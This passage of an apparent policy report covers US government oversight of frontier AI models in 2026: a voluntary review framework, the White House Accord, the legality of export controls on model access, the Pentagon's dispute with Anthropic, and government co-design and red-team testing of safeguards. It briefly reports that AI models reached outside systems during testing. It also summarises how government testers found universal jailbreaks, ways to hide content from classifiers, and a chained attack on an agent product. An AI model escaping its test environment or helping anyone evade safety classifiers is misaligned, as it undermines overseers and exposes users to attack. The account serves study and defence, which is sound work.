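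The framework does not cover open-weight models. According to the sources, it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. A developer can therefore avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, although it would give up much of its income and control over misuse. The exclusion also leaves out the leading Chinese models. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for them.

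Some developers instead fear being left out. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source companies expect customers to drift towards closed models that look "government-approved", and that firms working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model. A voluntary review could become a mark of quality that only their largest competitors can get.

It is unclear how the framework has worked since August. In early September, sources told Axios that companies still did not know how to engage the government, who would review their models or which models were covered. By then, OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the highest level on the company's own scale of cybersecurity risk. If OpenAI took Astra through the framework, it did so while basic parts of the procedure were unsettled. In October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank,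 still listed which models the framework covers among the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

The order does not require a developer or the government to announce a review, and it is not publicly clear whether Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was reviewed or, if so, what officials asked for. For both Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6, the publicly visible part of the government's role concerned access.

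### Is it licensing in practice?

The United States has no general licensing system for AI models, which would make it unlawful to sell a model without the government's permission. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says the order stops short of formal licensing and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

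Critics from different political camps argue that the voluntary review works much like a mandatory one in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that together they did. The government decided which models needed a review, who could use them first and when the public could have them. Conner treats the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer and calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

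Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reaches a similar view from the opposite starting point. He told Nolan that the administration was heading for a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. One disadvantage of informal control is that a company that holds back a model because officials asked it to may not have the published criteria, decision date and right of appeal that usually come with an ordinary licence application.

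The administration replies that it is collaborating with an industry it does not want to regulate. Trump did reject the mandatory draft, the framework reportedly leaves out every open model, and the companies themselves praised the order. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the White House in September, again spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Officials can also say that GPT-5.6 reached the public within two weeks, much faster than the 90 days in the rejected draft.

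What happens to companies that refuse is better evidence than either side's description, but there are few cases, and none is a clear-cut refusal of a pre-release review.

Anthropic says it let the government test Fable 5 before launch. The administration accuses the company of refusing a demand to fix or withdraw the model once it was on sale, which Anthropic denies. The June order therefore does not show that the government punishes developers for skipping a review. It does show that a company can take part in one and still lose its model three days after launch, and that an official request can become a binding order within an afternoon.

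Conner also points to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Since February the Defense Department has been fighting in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk", after it tried to negotiate the terms of the military's use of its models. That dispute was over a contract, and Sacks has denied any link to the export controls. Still, any other developer considering a refusal would notice that the firm that had argued most openly with the government was also the one that faced both the designation and the export controls.

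OpenAI objected to the request but complied, and its model reached the public 13 days later. Its motives are less clear than Conner suggests. If Axios' source is right, OpenAI had been cooperating on the release since before 12 June, so fear of an order like the one against Anthropic cannot explain all of its cooperation. But the company had planned an open launch, and the request to limit it became public less than two weeks after that order. A short delay probably seemed better than risking the loss, for an unpredictable period, of a model that customers already depended on.

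Developers also have milder reasons to agree. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". Most large developers sell to the government or hope to. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stay out risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

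The critics are therefore right that a leading developer cannot treat a request from the administration like one from a customer. But the evidence does not support the claim that this is a full licensing system. Conner writes that the government determines the standards that models must meet, yet nobody has shown that officials set a standard for GPT-5.6 or made its release depend on a particular safeguard. The evidence does show that they influenced when the model was released and who could use it first. No developer seems eager to test the limits of that influence by releasing a covered model without a review.

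### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers how companies supervise themselves. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing, and the accord responds to these incidents more than to misuse by customers.

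The accord's text came largely from the industry. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials reportedly helped to shape it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. There is no sign that either company has suffered for it. This is weak evidence about the risk of refusing a review, however, because the accord set no penalties even for companies that sign and then ignore it, and because Microsoft had already agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

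The accord sets out four layers of control but gives no dates. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the layers in detail. On 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the White House published deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | Task | Deadline |
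|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
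| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but most of them are for hiring people and holding meetings. A company could meet every deadline without changing any of its safeguards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company writes the minimum standards for its own controls.

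Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement. The signatories and some officials disagree about how much the accord settles. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

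The external auditor is the only new participant from outside the company, and the company chooses it. The auditor can examine the controls and report a failure to the board committee, but the accord gives it no power to order a repair or delay a release. US law requires listed companies to publish an outside auditor's opinion on their accounts, so investors can see when an auditor objects. The reported terms of the accord include no similar requirement, and an auditor has little leverage over a company if the findings stay private.

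The board committee has more authority, since it is supposed to make sure the company fixes what the auditors find, and directors can stop a release, as they could before the accord. The committee's members may be independent of management, but they sit on the company's own board.

The two arrangements give government officials information and influence, but no formal power to change a safeguard or hold back a model. When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market, it relied on export control law, which existed long before either arrangement.

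## What law lets the US government withdraw a model or press for changes to it?

No US law gives a government department a general power to take an AI model off the market. Export control law, the basis of the June 2026 order, exists mainly to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and that lawyers doubt the controls cover a chatbot at all. Officials who want a developer to change a model can also apply informal pressure or use the government's buying power, though the Constitution limits both.

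### Can a chatbot's answer be an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports for reasons of national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does so through the Export Administration Regulations, which allow it to send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. A public rule often follows. BIS normally has a suspect buyer in mind, but the June letter covered every foreign national in the world.

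According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited two provisions as the legal basis for the letter. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses and users from a set list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. It is an odd basis for denying access to a British hospital, because Britain is not on the list. The department's best defence is that the rule also lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to such users, since someone in Moscow can use an account opened in London.

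The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. These controls apply to technologies that several agencies have identified together through a process that includes public comment. Officials have not publicly said that they identified the two Anthropic models this way.

Commerce also had to show that there was an export. Sending a controlled item out of the country counts as one. Inside the United States, the deemed-export rule treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, a company in San Francisco that shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa has exported the code to India. The rule exempts US permanent residents.

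Whether Anthropic exported anything by answering a prompt depends on what the controlled item is. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model separately.

The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. They fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a control on them would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, but not ordinary users.

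The argument for controlling outputs is that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Some hacking tools are controlled items, so an exploit that the model writes for a foreign customer might qualify, and the customer has clearly received it. But most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. Rozenshtein points out that to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed. The letter also imposed the licence requirement on the models by name and did not mention particular outputs.

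The remaining theory, based on access, is the broadest and the weakest. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets text back without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code.

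Commerce could reply that access to a model is enough to copy it. In a technique called distillation, a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run and people mostly cannot read, even though a skilled engineer can with much effort reconstruct the readable source code from it. If that possibility does not amount to a release, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not either.

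The comparison is more helpful for a foreign student in Boston than for a user in London, because the exclusion applies only inside the United States and sending object code abroad is still an export. The comparison also becomes weaker as distillation improves.

The essay also offers Anthropic the defence that the regulations exempt software its maker has made widely available, and Fable 5 was on sale to the general public. This defence fits poorly with the argument about access, because if customers never receive the model, it is hard to say that Anthropic has published it. Mythos 5 has an even weaker claim to the exemption because only selected partners could use it.

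Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, called the government's authority plausible. The Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain", but both found it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. On the arguments so far, Commerce had a strong case for keeping the weights from foreigners and a reasonable one for controlling answers that contain working attack tools. But it had to rely on the theory that remote use is an export to cut off ordinary foreign users, and their exclusion led Anthropic to withdraw the models worldwide. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged that theory, but the controls ended a week later.

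Other laws may not have served the government better. The Biden administration put some model weights on the export control list, but the Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded that rule in May 2025. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the Treasury sanction a wider range of dealings, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

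### A bill to cover remote access

Congress has been considering a similar gap in the law for chips. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced American chip may still be able to rent one in a data centre and use it over the internet. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's licensing and penalty powers over exports of controlled items to cover remote access to them. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that BIS does not currently treat providing cloud computing as an export.

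The vote suggests that most members thought existing law was inadequate, or at least unclear. The bill's Senate sponsors said that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). If so, in June Commerce claimed a power that the House had voted to create five months earlier.

This is evidence against the access theory, but it isn't conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably has already, and courts interpret the law Congress enacted, not a later bill that only one chamber approved. The think tank IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority, but criticises the Senate version for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A law about renting computing power might not cover someone who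 only sends prompts to a model, so even this bill could fail to resolve the Fable 5 question.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for it on 25 June (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate does not appear to have passed it since. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters in Congress will have to reintroduce it.

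### How a ban can shape a safeguard

The June order controlled who could use the two models. Neither provision that Commerce cited expressly allows officials to specify a safeguard, such as what a classifier must block or how often it may make mistakes. By contrast, the EU's AI Act expressly provides for safety measures and recalls.

Officials can still influence a model's safeguards through the conditions they set for lifting an order. Suppose Commerce bars foreign access to a model, then tells the developer it will reconsider once the model stops helping users search for software flaws. The developer has no legal duty to make the change, but it loses customers every day the order stands, and it can offer a stricter filter much sooner than it can win a lawsuit. Because no written rule required the filter, it may look like the company's own choice.

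The department keeps this influence after it lifts the order if it reserves the right to restore the controls, as it did with Fable 5. A developer then has a reason to consult officials before loosening a filter, even if they never demand it.

An ordinary export licence at least states its conditions in writing. BIS routinely attaches terms, such as limits on who may use an item, and could try to write a safeguard into a licence for a model. The company could then see what it had to do, and could argue that a term was unrelated to foreign military intelligence. Just Security urged Commerce in June to publish guidance on the threat it saw and the steps a developer must take to end such an order.

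Congress could also create an open system in which an agency approves models before release. *Governing AI R&D*, by Mark and Scher (2025), concludes that the Constitution would probably permit such a system but that it would need a new statute, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* similarly argues that the president could not lawfully have made the review in Executive Order 14409 mandatory without relying on a statute, and the order cites none.

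### When a request becomes a threat

Officials often ask companies to do things they have no power to order, and this is usually legal. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, becomes relevant when officials threaten punishment to suppress speech through a private company.

The leading early case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island state commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and it gave the lists to the police. A police officer usually visited one distributor soon after each list arrived to ask what he had done about it, and the distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission could not ban a book or fine anyone.

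In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to drop it. It alleged that she had told Lloyd's executives she would be less interested in their unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to shun it, but they may not coerce a company in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. To tell the difference, a court considers the official's tone, any power the official has over the company, whether the company perceived a threat and whether the official mentioned consequences.

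Suppose a Commerce official asks a developer to stop its model from criticising the president's tariffs. If the official only argues that the answers are wrong, the developer can disagree, and there is no violation. If the official adds that the company's next model is due for government review, the request looks much more like the one in *Vullo*. After June 2026 an official might not need to mention the review, since every developer knows what the department did to Fable 5. But the official's power is only one factor, because if it were enough by itself, any request from a regulator would be unconstitutional.

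A developer would also have to show that the pressure affected protected speech, which is less certain for a chatbot than for a book. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to produce, but not the model's weights or the model itself as a speaker. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the companion service Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has not decided the issue.

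Users would find it harder to sue than the developer would. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people sued over the removal of their social media posts, which they blamed on pressure from the Biden administration. The Supreme Court dismissed their case because they could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible. A user blocked by a safety classifier would face the same difficulty, especially if nobody outside the company and the government knew who had set the threshold.

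### Security filters and political answers

Both sides say the June dispute was about help with hacking. A demand to block such help is much easier to defend than the hypothetical request about tariffs. A working exploit can damage a hospital's network whatever its user believes, whereas criticism of tariffs can hurt the government only by persuading people. US courts are most hostile to restrictions that single out a viewpoint, and they rarely let the government suppress an opinion because it might persuade people.

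However, a security purpose doesn't exempt a filter from the First Amendment. A classifier that blocks an attacker may also stop a lecturer from getting an explanation of a well-known software flaw. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program, and a federal court in California agreed that his source code was speech. As Mark and Scher note, the case does not bind other courts, but it shows that calling something an export does not settle whether it is speech. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even where the help was only speech.

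A government would therefore have a good chance of defending a narrow rule that stops a model from writing attack code, but a poorer chance of defending a filter that blocks most discussion of computer security. Demands that use security language about opinions, such as a request to block "hostile propaganda" about a war, would be the hardest to classify. One useful check is whether officials would also want a similar answer blocked if it favoured their own side.

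### The government as a customer

The government has more freedom when it buys a model than when it regulates one. Like any customer, it can ask for what it wants and buy elsewhere if a company refuses. Ordinary negotiations can lead a company to change a safeguard without any threat. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to give the agency suitable access.

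President Trump used this buying power in July 2025, when he signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "dogmas" a model should not favour. Contracts must include these terms, and a vendor that breaks them and does not fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model.

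The order's neutrality requirement would face serious constitutional problems if it applied to everyone, because it restricts which views developers' models may promote. It is easier to defend as a purchasing rule. The order says that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market, and it lets vendors meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. But developers often sell much the same model to everyone, and some may find it easier to change the public version than to maintain a separate one for the government. The Supreme Court limited this kind of influence in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), holding that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use funding conditions to control what the recipient says elsewhere.

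The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, began because the department wanted fewer limits on a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a contract that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits on the military's systems and could not see the military's prompts. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated surveillance by AI.

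On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply the model without its limits. He was in effect threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed a few days later.

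### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon based its designation on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Actions challenged | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
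| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government argued that a contract negotiation involved no protected speech. Lin rejected this, citing *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can apply to government pressure on business relationships. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she saw a permanent government-wide ban and an order that contractors shun the company as uses of sovereign power that went far beyond a customer's decision to stop buying.

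Lin also found the security case weak. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government produced no evidence that the company could access a model after delivery. The day after the designation became final, the official whose memo had justified it wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, thinks Lin demanded too much of the military. He argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the military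 considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found that Hegseth had broken neither the statute nor the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called his decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

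The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling covers the wider measures, such as the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. By 20 November, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects that it will, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

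If the September ruling stands, it could affect other companies that sell to the military. The majority accepted that a supplier's ability to change how its next model behaves can be a security risk when the supplier disagrees with the Pentagon about the model's use. Every developer has that ability, because they use it to build behaviour restrictions. Anthropic warned in its petition that the decision would expose US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

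## What do government experts add when they help build a safeguard?

A government's legal powers may explain why a developer accepts officials' help with a safeguard, but they aren't evidence that the help improves the safeguard. The best-documented example of such help is the nuclear-weapons classifier that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in 2025. Most other government work on safeguards has been testing, from which developers have learned a lot about how safeguards fail but much less about who should design them.

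### The case for co-design

A company that wants to stop its model from helping someone build a nuclear weapon has to know which facts would help, and governments keep many of those facts secret. Without them, the company is likely to block both too little and too much. It may allow a dull-looking detail that would solve a weapon builder's hardest problem, and it may block a textbook subject that only sounds alarming. An official with a security clearance can correct both mistakes. The case for government help is weaker for hacking, which private security companies also study closely, although intelligence agencies may know more about what particular attackers are planning.

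Government testers also see models from several companies, so when they find a weakness in one developer's filter, they can check for it in others, as far as confidentiality allows. The June dispute over Fable 5 depended largely on whether weaker models could find the same software flaws, and Anthropic ran that comparison itself. A government body with access to all the models could also have run it, and officials might have accepted its result more readily.

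Competition gives governments another reason to take part. A company annoys a paying customer immediately when its filter blocks a harmless request, but the victim of a harmful request it misses is usually a stranger, and nobody may ever trace the damage to the model. A company can therefore gain customers by loosening its filters. Rishi Sunak, who created UK AISI as prime minister, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Strict filters also achieve less if attackers can switch to a laxer rival, and the UK government reported in December 2025 that protection still varied between companies.

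Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because it thinks no US state can fully provide the expertise, resources and access required.

Only the government's secret knowledge is a strong argument for co-design. Testers who have seen many models can pass on what they have learned as advice, and a government can set a common standard for results without helping to build anyone's filter. But if officials know what a filter should block and cannot explain why, they more or less have to help decide what it covers.

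### The nuclear-weapons classifier

In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models, or attacking them to find weaknesses, in a secure environment. After a year of this testing, they drew up a list of risk indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier.

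Testing the classifier was difficult because neither side could show the other its most useful data. The NNSA had to protect classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They used artificial data instead. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate a larger set, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the set had more than 300 prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

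In preliminary tests, the classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. Since these errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful.

Real conversations are nothing like that. If the set had exactly 300 prompts, only about 81 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 81. Even a much lower rate would matter in practice because, as with filters A and B, harmful requests are probably so rare that most of the people flagged would be innocent. Anthropic's test therefore could not support its suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate discussions. The company also doesn't say whether it kept back fresh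 prompts for the final measurement. If it reused the prompts it had used to adjust the classifier, the results would look better than they should.

Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, the same day Axios published *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The classifier was already running on a share of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to the company's monitoring. It soon produced false positives. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless because it had more context.

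The classifier also flagged prompts from some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, since nobody had written those prompts with the classifier in mind. But it is an anecdote, and Anthropic has given no detection or false-positive rate for real traffic.

The project meets the definition of co-design because the NNSA helped decide what the classifier should look for. Anthropic did the engineering, and it doesn't say who chose the threshold at which the classifier flags a conversation. The agency's list probably helped, given what the NNSA knows about warheads, but nobody outside the project can tell how much because Anthropic didn't publish results for a classifier built without it. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,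 so that other developers could build something similar with the NNSA if they chose.

### Testing by CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI and UK AISI have worked on safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies described the work in September 2025. The companies gave the government testers far more access than any customer gets. Anthropic supplied early versions of its classifiers, along with models whose protections ranged from none to full. It also shared internal documents about how the safeguards worked and where they had failed before, and let the testers watch the classifiers' scores in real time. At critical stages, the teams were in touch every day.

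According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI prototypes of safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and models without some of their guardrails. UK AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. OpenAI switched off parts of the system on request so testers could attack the remaining parts separately.

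Government testers found ways to mislead Anthropic's classifiers or hide harmful content from them, as well as several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched individual flaws, but in one case it restructured its safeguards because a patch would have stopped one jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness. The AI Security Institute reports finding dozens of vulnerabilities in the two companies' biological safeguards.

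According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the company's full system of biological safeguards substantially stronger after working on it for months. The institute's testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but it would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

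In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an outsider impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The fix protected users from attackers and did not restrict what the model would do for them, so the case isn't evidence about behaviour restrictions. It does show that a small government team could find something serious that the developer had missed.

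Nearly all of this information comes from the companies. The two government bodies confirmed the collaboration in short statements, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, but both refer readers to the companies' posts for details. None of these sources gives the total hours that government staff spent. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours, but that figure is for other tests of its biological safeguards.

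CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST says that the agreements support testing in classified environments and that experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

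The agreements also support what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". These could include changes to a classifier, but the company decides whether to make them. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, so the centre can test what the models themselves can do. These tests may help officials decide whether a model needs strong restrictions, but they don't show whether the restrictions work. The number of evaluations is therefore a poor guide to how much CAISI has contributed to safeguards.

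The UK AI Security Institute's agreements overlap with CAISI's. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI did. The work includes safeguard testing.

### How long safeguards hold

UK AISI often measures a safeguard by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. When the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the UK government announced that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

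In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months (Davies, 2025). Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Safeguards had improved because some developers had put engineering effort into them, so developers probably can't rely on smarter models becoming safer by themselves.

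The 2026 results are less encouraging. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final fix because the version it received had a configuration problem.

In June, UK AISI tested the launch version of Fable 5. SC Media reports that AISI took a few hours to find a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and about two days to extend it to multi-step tasks. Anthropic said at the time that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so it evidently did not count this one as universal.

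OpenAI prepared more thoroughly for GPT-5.6, which it released to the public in July. It spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The jailbreaks didn't seem to make the model any less capable. OpenAI worked to block each one reported, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

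Testers needed hours to break safeguards in both 2025 and 2026, but the figures aren't fully comparable, so they don't show that safeguards have stopped improving. Much of the earlier work concerned biology, and the later tests concerned hacking, where harmful and legitimate requests look more alike. The attackers have also improved. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its testers also saw GPT-5.6's exact policy wording and its monitor's reasoning, so a criminal without that information would probably need longer. OpenAI has since reported that its newer model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests measured the model's own refusals, whereas UK AISI's testers attacked the complete system.

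### Could private experts do as well?

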